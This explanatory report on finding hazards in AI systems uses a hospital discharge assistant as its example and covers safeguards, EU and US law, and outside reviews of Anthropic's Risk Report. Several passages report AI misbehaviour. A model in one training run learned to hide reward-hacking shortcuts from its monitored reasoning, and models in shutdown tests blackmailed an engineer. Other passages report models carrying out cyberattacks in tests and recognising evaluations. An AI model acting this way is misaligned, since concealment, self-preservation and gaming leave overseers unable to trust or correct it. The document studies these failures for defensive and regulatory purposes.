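Per-risk mitigation is still the better choice for a known, severe risk with well-understood causes. For example, a short program can check every penicillin order against the patient's recorded allergies. Engineers can test this program thoroughly, and it rarely interferes with a correct order. The shared safeguards are much weaker against this mistake, which can kill within minutes. A pharmacist who misses one wrong order in 20 would let some of these orders through, and limiting the supply to three days doesn't protect the patient from the first dose.

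Some measures are hard to classify. The kidney overdose might lead the developer to add software that reads scanned pages, but that software would also find scanned allergy notes and letters from family doctors. When a known hazard has several possible fixes, a team should usually prefer one that removes a cause shared by other hazards.

### A penalty that hid the problem

A safeguard can remove the signs of a hazard without removing the hazard itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google. During training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and it may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can look there for signs of a shortcut. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

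The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

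If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts, those not mentioned in the reasoning, would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned ones would have seen a fall from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although it comes from only two runs. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

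Something similar could happen in the hospital. Suppose clinicians complain about drafts with the note "based on last month's kidney result", and the developer trains the assistant to produce fewer of them. The assistant might learn to look for newer results or just to leave out the note. The number of notes would fall either way. To find out which had happened, the developer would need a measure not used in training, such as checking some doses against the original records.

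Written reasoning may become less useful as a warning sign even if nobody penalises it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A safeguard that relies on reading the reasoning could therefore get weaker when the developer installs a newer model.

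### Narrow and broad training

Developers can also train a model to behave better, either on the failure they have found or on something more general. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared the two at Anthropic. They used fictional tests in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases, averaged over three such tests. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples, measured in tokens (word fragments):

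| Examples | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the tests, where the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

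The last set looks least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. It still worked as well as the test-like set 28 times larger. Its quality mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour was 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

The models differed more in a separate automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour there, and the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues consider the narrow training risky because it makes the test less able to detect a remaining problem. A hospital that trained the assistant on its own test records would face the same risk. A perfect score afterwards could mean that the assistant checks the date of every result, or only that it handles those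 kidney results correctly.

In another experiment, broad material also helped. Documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. For a narrow problem, such as one trick for getting round a model's training, Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the problem is sensible.

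Their experiments mostly used small and medium-sized Claude models, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Lindsey is more cautious about this kind of training in general. He writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and behaviour, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from a post about research priorities, not an experimental result, but it comes from people who study the same company's models. Broad training is probably worth doing as a shared safeguard, but nobody can say in advance which unlisted hazards it will cover.

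The developer of the discharge assistant could at least measure how far the assistant's training carries over to cases it didn't cover. The developer could train the assistant to check the dates of kidney results and explain why this matters, then test it on outdated liver results and old allergy notes kept out of the training.

### Layers that fail together

Because any one safeguard can fail, engineers usually combine several, so that a hazard causes harm only if it gets past all of them. Suppose three barriers stand between a wrong draft and the patient, and each fails 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

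0.01³ = 0.000001

or one in a million. But barriers can also fail for the same reason, which engineers call *common-cause failure*. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The shared cause accounts for almost all of this, so a fourth barrier with the same weakness would make practically no difference. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the figure to about one in 10,000.

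The hospital should therefore look for anything that several barriers rely on. If the assistant, the dose filter and the pharmacist's screen all get the kidney result from the same document reader, one scan it fails to read defeats all three. A second language model that checks the drafts may miss the same errors as the first, particularly if both come from the same developer. The clinician and the pharmacist may both be tired on a busy night. The team can list the data, software, people and suppliers behind each barrier and see which appear more than once.

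Showing that the remaining failures are independent will be much harder, because confirming the one-in-a-million figure would take about three million tests without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that validating independence isn't feasible, although people can gain modest confidence in it and notice signs that it is absent.

They also doubt that independence is likely, because some situations are hard for every system. In a San Francisco accident, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Developers could train two perception systems on different datasets and still have no similar example in either.

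Layers of protection are still useful when nobody can measure how independent they are. Bloomfield and Rushby write that nuclear plants usually have three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system stops it if it exceeds those limits. The claim that the plant is safe relies on the shutdown system, which engineers build and check to the highest standard. The limitation system almost certainly reduces how often the plant has to shut down, which is disruptive and expensive, but nobody has to prove exactly by how much.

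### Relying less on the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for AI. Aircraft makers can justify a claim that failures are extremely rare because their engineers understand the design, and tests only have to support that understanding. Nobody understands a learned model this well, and tests alone can't make up for that gap. Designers should therefore rely as little as possible on the model and surround it with *guards*, programs that check its actions while it runs and step in when an action would break a safety rule. If a guard is conventional software, engineers can examine it in the usual way and base the claim of safety on it.

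A clear example is a pilotless aircraft flown by AI, which is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system tracks its position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if it strays. The engineers don't need a list of reasons why the AI might fly the wrong way.

Self-driving cars are harder to guard because the guard has to recognise what is on the road, and usually only a learned system can do this well. A simple guard can brake for an obstacle, but it may brake too abruptly or too often. A guard with learned perception could react earlier and more smoothly, but engineers can't verify it, and it may miss the same pedestrian that the car's main system missed. One argument for the simple guard is that a car about to crash can only brake or swerve, however it got into that situation. But forward collisions aren't the only danger, and one American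 study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using both guards, so that the learned one prevents most emergencies and the simple one rarely has to act.

Designers can also change the task to make a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track doesn't need to recognise other traffic. Narrowing the task also excludes other hazards. A medical advice system doesn't need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, so designers can make such queries impossible.

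Ordinary software can check the hospital's medication orders by comparing the drug and dose with a table, as with the aircraft. The letter is more like the car, because checking that it gives a true account of the patient's stay requires something that can read. Reading a scanned page also takes learned software. The hospital could avoid that by having the laboratory send every result as a typed entry and rejecting any order for a blood thinner without a typed kidney result from the current stay. If the assistant also can't send messages, nurses can't easily start using it to answer patients' questions, even if nobody on the team foresaw that use.

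Bloomfield and Rushby argue from design principles and don't compare accident rates with and without guards. They also describe language models as having no explicit picture of the world and expect them to fail often, a description that fits today's models less well than older ones. But their main argument doesn't depend on this, because a model that fails less often isn't necessarily easier to understand, and a claim of very rare failure would still need evidence that tests can't supply.

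### Expanding in steps

Gradual rollout limits how many patients a fault can reach before anyone notices. Suppose an update puts a wrong dose in 1 per cent of orders and staff take three days to discover this. If 40 hospitals with 50 discharges a day install the update together, about 60 patients get a wrong dose. If one hospital installs it first, the number is one or two. But a fault that affects one patient in 10,000 would turn up in that hospital only about once in 200 days, so a pilot of a few months could easily miss it.

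How quickly a developer can expand a system's use depends on what else they know about it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is about even. If engineers also have good reason to believe the design has no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure. A new type of aircraft can therefore enter service in small numbers, and each year without failure helps justify a larger fleet the next year.

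Learned models do not warrant this prior confidence. After 1,000 discharges without a serious fault, the hospital has roughly an even chance that the next 1,000 will also go without one. By the same reasoning, the chance for the next 10,000 is only about one in 11. It is therefore safer to expand in small steps than to go from one ward to the whole hospital at once, and a clean record with adults is little evidence that the assistant will be safe in the children's ward.

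The first patients also face more risk than later ones. The hospital could start with a ward whose patients return for a check within a few days, so staff can correct a wrong dose early.

### What shared safeguards cost

A shared safeguard affects many discharges in which nothing is wrong. Suppose a program flags unusual-looking orders, and ten of 10,000 orders have a wrong dose. The program flags nine of the ten, and 5 per cent of the correct orders. Clinicians then see about 500 false alarms, or about 55 for each error the program catches, and may start to dismiss warnings without reading them. A less sensitive program would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

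Limiting what the assistant does returns work to people, who also make mistakes. Suppose tired doctors write a wrong dose in one order in 100, while the assistant and a clinician together miss a wrong dose in one order in 500. Banning the assistant from those orders would make wrong doses five times as common. The ban could still be right if the assistant's rare errors are much worse, or if nobody has measured them well enough to trust the comparison.

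Human approval seems to be the most general safeguard because a clinician can object to anything, but it works only if clinicians check the drafts. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. If clinicians come to trust the drafts this much, the hospital has one fewer barrier than its managers think.

Attentive people can also misread a situation. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke filled the cabin. On earlier versions of the aircraft, cabin smoke would have pointed to the right engine, so the pilots shut that one down. Several instruments correctly showed that the problem was in the left engine, and passengers and flight attendants had identified it too. The left engine then failed, and the plane crashed near Kegworth, killing 47 people. A clinician who remembers that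 a patient's kidneys were fine last month could make a similar mistake, even with the new result on the screen.

A pharmacist who works out the dose before seeing the draft is less likely to accept an error in it. But at five minutes per order, checking 50 discharges a day would take her more than four hours. The hospital might therefore reserve this check for the most dangerous drugs, so even a shared safeguard depends partly on knowing where the worst hazards are.

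The hospital could test how well approval works by occasionally inserting a draft with a known error and withdrawing it before it reaches the pharmacy. If clinicians catch 19 of 20 such drafts in the first month and only 12 of 20 in the sixth, their approval has become a much weaker safeguard, and the hospital should give the assistant less freedom or the clinicians more time.

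## What the law requires and how a regulator can judge it

The EU's AI Act covers hazard identification mainly in Article 9, which applies to *high-risk* systems. These include AI that sorts job applicants and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The discharge assistant would probably count as a medical device because it proposes treatment. The Act gives most of the duties to the assistant's developer, which it calls the *provider*, and fewer to the hospital that uses it.

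### What Article 9 asks for

The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the process begins with "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. One known risk, long familiar to pharmacists, is that patients with weak kidneys can get too much of a blood thinner. A risk can be reasonably foreseeable even if it has never caused harm, if a competent team could have worked it out. For example, anyone familiar with hospital records knows that some pages are scans, so the developer could have predicted that the assistant would miss a result on one of them.

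This step covers only risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable, so the Act doesn't require a complete list. Nor does it require a provider to list every scenario for the foreseeable risks. A later paragraph of the Act refers to the risk that remains for "each hazard", but a provider can presumably satisfy that by listing classes of hazard.

This identification step covers only use for the intended purpose. When the provider estimates and evaluates the risks, it must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Using the assistant to answer patients' messages fits this definition well, because nurses who have a writing tool on their screen will probably try it on other kinds of writing.

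The provider must then adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures, but only against the risks of intended use. That requirement alone would let the developer evaluate the nurses' messages and then do nothing about them. Another paragraph closes most of this gap by requiring the provider to eliminate or reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated, as far as technically feasible.

The word "targeted" suggests mitigating each risk individually. A provider could also reduce the overall risk with shared safeguards, such as the short first supply of tablets, but the article doesn't mention them.

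Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The developer can make the assistant stop when a recent kidney result is missing, and it can warn the hospital that the software doesn't read scans, but it can't hire more clinicians for the night shift. Dobbe recommends a wider boundary that would include the managers who decide on staffing.

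Providers must consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems affect one another. These include record-keeping, information for users and human oversight. For example, a full log of the assistant's drafts makes errors easier to trace but also creates another store of patient data that could leak. The provider must give such interactions "due consideration", which is much less than testing all 4,950 pairs among a hundred measures.

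The residual risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Suppose the developer lists 100 hazards and accepts each one because it harms only one patient in 100,000. If the hazards rarely coincide, together they harm about one patient in 1,000, or 18 a year at a hospital with 50 discharges a day. A regulator might accept every hazard on the list but reject the total. The total should also include the risk from hazards missing from the list, because the article refers to the overall residual risk of the system, not the sum of the listed risks. The article gives no method for estimating this extra risk and no figure for what is acceptable.

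Providers have to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. Suppose a developer sets a limit of one wrong dose in 1,000 orders and then finds one wrong dose in 3,000 tests. The developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 640, so the tests don't show that the system meets the limit. A developer who chose the threshold afterwards could have picked one in 500 and passed with the same results.

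The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A developer who left children out of the analysis would at least need to explain why and make sure nobody installs the assistant in the children's ward.

### Who decides what was foreseeable

Article 9 doesn't define a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, and it requires the residual risk to be judged acceptable without specifying who decides. In practice, the provider decides first and records the decision in its own documents. For many medical devices, an independent certification body then checks that decision, but most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves. National authorities can examine the documents later, and a court may make the final decision if a patient is injured.

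European judges have faced a similar question about defective products. Under a 1985 directive, a producer could escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In a 1997 case between the European Commission and the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that this meant the most advanced accessible knowledge, whether or not the producer had it. To illustrate accessibility, the court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, contrasted research in an international English-language journal with research that an academic in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal.

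The ward's shorthand for doses is a little like the Manchurian paper, since no one has published it where the developer would normally look. But the developer could learn it by asking the ward pharmacist, so it is hard to call it inaccessible. The 1997 ruling doesn't govern the AI Act, and courts may read "reasonably foreseeable" more narrowly. But a developer who plans to install a system in a hospital and never speaks to the staff would have a weak defence under almost any reading.

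Hindsight can make an accident look easier to predict than it was. A regulator can reduce this bias by giving the pre-release documents to analysts who haven't heard about the accident. If eight of ten analysts list unread scans as a hazard, the developer should have listed them too. If none do, the hazard probably wasn't reasonably foreseeable, unless the developer had information that the analysts lacked.

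What a reasonable team can foresee also depends on its tools. If an inexpensive language model would have suggested unread scans as a hazard within a minute, a developer can hardly argue that nobody could have thought of them. It would be less fair to blame a team for overlooking a real hazard at number 740 in a list of 1,000 suggestions, most of them nonsense.

### Later dates and a missing standard

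Providers of high-risk systems don't have to comply with Article 9 yet. Its duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The discharge assistant would probably count as an embedded system.

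The delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A European standard could turn "reasonably foreseeable" into steps a team can follow. Once the EU officially recognises such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

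The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard for AI risk management, prEN 18228, but they hadn't finished it when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Without a final version, a developer has to work from the article itself and from standards for other fields, such as ISO 14971 for medical devices. ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to judge both individual and overall residual risk, so the developer of the discharge assistant has more guidance than the maker of a hiring system.

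### The code for general-purpose models

The rules for the models inside such products took effect earlier, in August 2025. They require companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce *systemic risks*. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the many products that rely on a model, so overdoses at one hospital wouldn't qualify.

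Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The text of its safety rules is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules.

*Measure 2.1* combines an open search with a fixed list. For the open search, the company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which are systemic. It must consider incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models. An appendix gives 37 possible sources of risk, from unreliable performance to conflict with other AI systems, and describes them as non-exhaustive. A team could use these sources much as a HAZOP team uses guide words.

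The fixed list, in Appendix 1.4, has four entries:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Every company that follows the Code must assess these four risks, even if its own search didn't find them. Any other risk that nobody thinks of will still be missing. A company can also think of a risk, decide it isn't systemic and leave it out of all later steps, so a regulator should ask to see the rejected risks too.

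Under *Measure 2.2*, the company develops scenarios for each risk it has identified. The Code requires an "appropriate" number and level of detail, so a selection is enough. For example, one scenario might describe a criminal group using the model to find a flaw in patient-record software and shut down 40 hospitals at once. The company could omit a variant that uses a different flaw with little harm if the same defence would stop both. It is more serious to omit a whole kind of attack, and Measure 2.2 has no step that would reveal the omission.

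*Measure 3.2*, on testing, deals more directly with unknown hazards. It requires some open-ended tests "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But these tests are part of analysing a risk the company has already identified. Testers who explore a model's skill at cyberattacks may notice something odd in another field, but the measure doesn't require them to look there. OpenAI's automated auditor, which read ordinary answers for anything unfamiliar, searched more broadly than the measure requires.

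*Measure 3.5* relies on other people to notice, after release, what the company missed. Its suggestions include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding faults. Unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who choose their own questions aren't limited to the company's list of risks, but they can find only what they have the time and skill to look for.

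Measure 4.1 requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose limit is one case in 100,000 answers needs an estimate below one in 500,000 to allow for a fivefold error, or below one in 2.1 million to allow for a 21-fold error like OpenAI's worst for GPT-5.4.

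Such a margin protects against bad estimates of listed risks. For unlisted risks, the company would have to add an allowance when it judges the overall systemic risk, which Measure 4.1 also requires to be acceptable. The Code doesn't explain how to calculate this allowance.

### Three American state laws

Three American states rely mainly on disclosure by the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier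 AI* (2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

The deadlines for reporting incidents differ considerably:

| Rules | Time to report |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
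| New York | 72 hours |

California's SB 53 doesn't require an exhaustive list either. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A faulty update that seriously injured 60 patients by giving them the wrong dose wouldn't meet this definition.

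An audit like the one in Illinois can establish whether a company did what its framework promised. It will reveal a missing hazard only if the auditors look for hazards that the framework doesn't mention.

### Harms that nobody could have known about

Most of these duties begin with a risk that somebody can identify. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that this is the wrong basis for regulating generative AI. Risk management developed alongside programs that engineers made as precise as possible, and it probably works well enough for AI that follows explicit rules. Generative models instead tend towards "infinite variety", and people use them in social settings that nobody fully understands. Regulation based on risk management therefore can't prevent harms that no one could have foreseen. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society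 learns, and prefers rules for particular uses, along with arrangements such as insurance to deal with harm when it occurs.

Her claim is almost true by definition for measures that each target one risk, but it doesn't hold for shared safeguards such as the three-day supply of tablets. Her argument is therefore a good criticism of the phrase "appropriate and targeted" in Article 9, but a weaker criticism of pre-release safety rules in general.

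An advantage of insurance is that an insurer doesn't need a list of causes. If one discharge in 10,000 leads to a claim of €200,000, the expected cost is €20 per discharge, whatever went wrong. But a new system has no history of claims, so the insurer has to estimate the rate. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the expected cost is €200 per discharge, and the insurer has charged a tenth of what it needed. Insurance also can't reverse a death, and patients won't claim if nobody connects their bleeding with the assistant.

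The rules about particular uses that she prefers are easier to combine with current law, because Article 9 already ties the analysis to a system's intended purpose. For instance, a regulator could forbid any AI-drafted order for a blood thinner without a typed kidney result from the current stay.

A more radical objection is that unknowable harms aren't risks. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. The AI Act's definition of risk includes probability, so a harm whose probability nobody can estimate seems to fall outside the Act. Critics conclude that a law about risk is the wrong tool for such harms. A developer could use the same argument to deny any duty to consider them.

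Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all row only partly answers the objection. An analyst can give that row a probability but not a severity, and the Act's definition of risk requires both.

Regulators can still require developers to take specific steps to look for hazards. They can't reasonably blame a developer for missing something unknowable, but they can check whether it interviewed the pharmacist, reviewed last year's medication errors and tested scanned pages. Much of Article 9 and the Code consists of requirements like these. But a team can hold every meeting and fill in every form without learning anything, so regulators also have to check some of the results.

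Thresholds for specified outcomes are less open to this problem. Suppose a rule requires that fewer than one in 10,000 approved orders contain a dangerous overdose, whatever the cause. The developer would need about 30,000 tests without such an overdose to support a claim of compliance. But the threshold applies only to the outcome it specifies, so it would not count a letter that included another patient's history.

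Precaution means acting on a possible harm before the evidence is complete. The Code recognises this principle for systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed from scientific data. Its guidance here is modest and says that companies should consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. A stricter version would keep a system small, or off the market, until people knew more about it. Starting the assistant on one ward is a precaution of this kind. The principle doesn't determine how long to wait, though, and during the wait tired doctors continue to write letters that also contain mistakes.

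### Agreeing with a verdict but not with the argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of the hardest kind of case for a regulator to judge. One section assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning goals or tendencies in a model that its developers didn't intend. The argument consists of eight claims, several of which concern problems the company hasn't found. One is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with experience of earlier models, work with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models and an assessment of their alignment. Another claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", in effect that the company has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

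Anthropic rated the risk "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the rating was "very low" in February and that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Three of Anthropic's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public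 version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer needs to know how often a company's tests would miss a real problem. To take an invented example, suppose a reviewer begins with a 10 per cent belief that a model is dangerously misaligned. If the tests pass 90 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of misaligned ones, a pass lowers that belief only to 9 per cent. If they passed just 5 per cent of misaligned models, a pass would lower it to about 0.6 per cent. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which could let a misaligned model pass.

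A verdict that relies on limited capabilities also goes out of date when the models improve. An inspector might rightly find little risk in the discharge assistant because it drafts orders only for vitamins, even though nobody checks the drafts properly. But the hospital couldn't use that verdict to justify letting the assistant prescribe blood thinners. The Code requires companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Here, the first condition listed should be an increase in the models' capabilities.

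Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the company's evidence themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but didn't change their conclusions. Criticism is fairly credible when the company could have blocked it and didn't, but praise published under the same terms would deserve more suspicion.

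METR received extensive non-public data for a second review, which covered the section on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. A regulator who can't publish everything should insist on at least these two disclosures.

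Outside reviews can also improve the argument. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report's section on automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR later published an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing such reports is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. If she is right, a regulator of the most advanced models has to rely largely on judgement for now. The discharge assistant is easier to regulate, because a pharmacist can usually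 tell whether a dose was wrong.

### Questions to ask about a hazard list

A regulator can ask a developer for evidence that would probably look different if many hazards were missing from its list, but can't ask for proof that the list is complete.

| Question | Evidence the developer could produce |
|---|---|
| What did the team leave out of the analysis? | A diagram of the system and its surroundings, with a list of exclusions and reasons |
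| Where did each hazard come from? | The source of every entry, including interviews with ward staff |
| Which hazards did the team reject? | The rejected entries, with the reason for each |
| Did a separate team find anything new? | Both lists, the matches between them and a capture–recapture estimate |
| Do real incidents fit the listed classes? | A sorted sample of incident reports that the team hadn't seen |
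| How common could a serious hazard be without showing up in the tests? | The number of independent tests, the failures and the share of errors that the checker notices |
| What limits the harm from an unlisted hazard? | Trials of the shared safeguards, and a list of what they all depend on |
| Would the method have found a problem? | Results on a copy of the system with planted faults |
| What would change the decision to release? | Thresholds and conditions with a date before the tests |

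A regulator can test class-level completeness with little effort by having incident reports sorted. It could randomly choose 60 reports of medication errors from hospitals that the developer hasn't worked with, and ask a pharmacist to place each one in a class on the list. If all 60 fit, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 5 per cent of such reports would fall outside the list. If four don't fit, the developer needs to add up to four classes and has good reason to look for more.

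The pharmacist should accept a match only if the developer has a check that would catch the error in the report. Otherwise a hazard as vague as "the assistant does something harmful" would match every report. Most of the older reports will be about orders that people wrote, so those won't include mistakes that only a language model makes.

Planted faults can fill some of that gap. An outsider could plant ten faults in a copy of the system, such as a changed dose limit in the drug table or a document reader that skips every fifth page. If the developer's team finds nine of them, the regulator can put some trust in its list of hazards for the real system, but if it finds only three, a short list is weak evidence that the real system has few hazards. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, so the test is better at exposing a poor method than at confirming a good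 one.

A regulator can act directly on the list of exclusions. If the developer hasn't tested the AI system on notes in other languages, the regulator can limit approval to records in the languages the developer has tested. If the developer reports no exclusions, the regulator should ask what happens when the record system is down.

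## Finding missed hazards after release

The developer's analysis and the regulator's questions both miss some hazards, which turn up only when people use the system. A million uses a day produce more cases than any test, including many that nobody would have thought to test. But the developer learns of a hazard only if someone notices the fault and reports it, or if a log records it.

### How long a rare fault takes to reach the developer

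Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million uses of a popular AI service, and people use the service a million times a day. The fault then occurs about every 10 days. If people report only 5 per cent of the occurrences, the first report takes 200 days on average to reach the developer. With p as the fault's rate, u as the number of uses per day and r as the share of occurrences that people report, the average wait is

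T = 1 / (p × u × r)

The actual wait can be much longer than the average, T, of 200 days. If occurrences are independent, the chance that no report has arrived after t days is e^(−t/T), which is 37 per cent after 200 days and 5 per cent after 600. A developer who investigates only after a third complaint will wait 600 days on average.

How many people the fault affects before the first report doesn't depend on how busy the service is. If people report one occurrence in 20, the fault occurs 20 times on average up to and including the first report, whether that takes 200 days or two. It then continues until the developer acts. If that takes d days, the expected total is

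1/r + p × u × d

For the rare fault, a 30-day delay in responding adds only three occurrences to the 20, so better reporting helps more than a faster reaction. A faster reaction helps more with a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses, because the first report arrives after about half an hour but a three-day delay adds 3,000 occurrences.

The discharge assistant is used far less often. Across 40 hospitals with 50 discharges a day each, a fault that affects one patient in 10,000 occurs every five days on average. If hospitals report 5 per cent of cases, the developer hears of the fault after about 100 days. A single hospital that relied on its own reports would wait an average of 4,000 days, or about 11 years, so hospitals gain a great deal by sending their reports to one place.

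### From a report back to the hazard list

Automatic logs don't rely on anyone filling in a form. For each discharge, the hospital could store the version of the model, the pages it read, the draft, the clinician's changes and the final order. The log would then record an error whenever a clinician corrected a dose. A program could also list patients who return with a bleed within 30 days, for a pharmacist to reread their orders. This could find the 81-year-old patient even if nobody had connected her bleed with the assistant, provided she came back to the same hospital.

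People can report faults that no program checks for. For example, a family doctor will probably notice if a discharge letter includes another patient's history, but needs to know whom to tell.

Suppose the doctor phones about the 81-year-old patient's dose. The pharmacist opens the log and finds that the assistant never received the text of the scanned page. She searches for other patients with a blood thinner order and a scanned kidney result. She finds 14, three of whom are still taking too much, and phones them.

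Next, the team goes back to its hazard list. "Wrong dose" is already on it, so the team needs a better check rather than a new class. It should also ask what else the document reader could miss, such as liver results and allergy notes. If the report had been about patient details leaking during a drug lookup, and no class on the list covered that, the team would have to add one.

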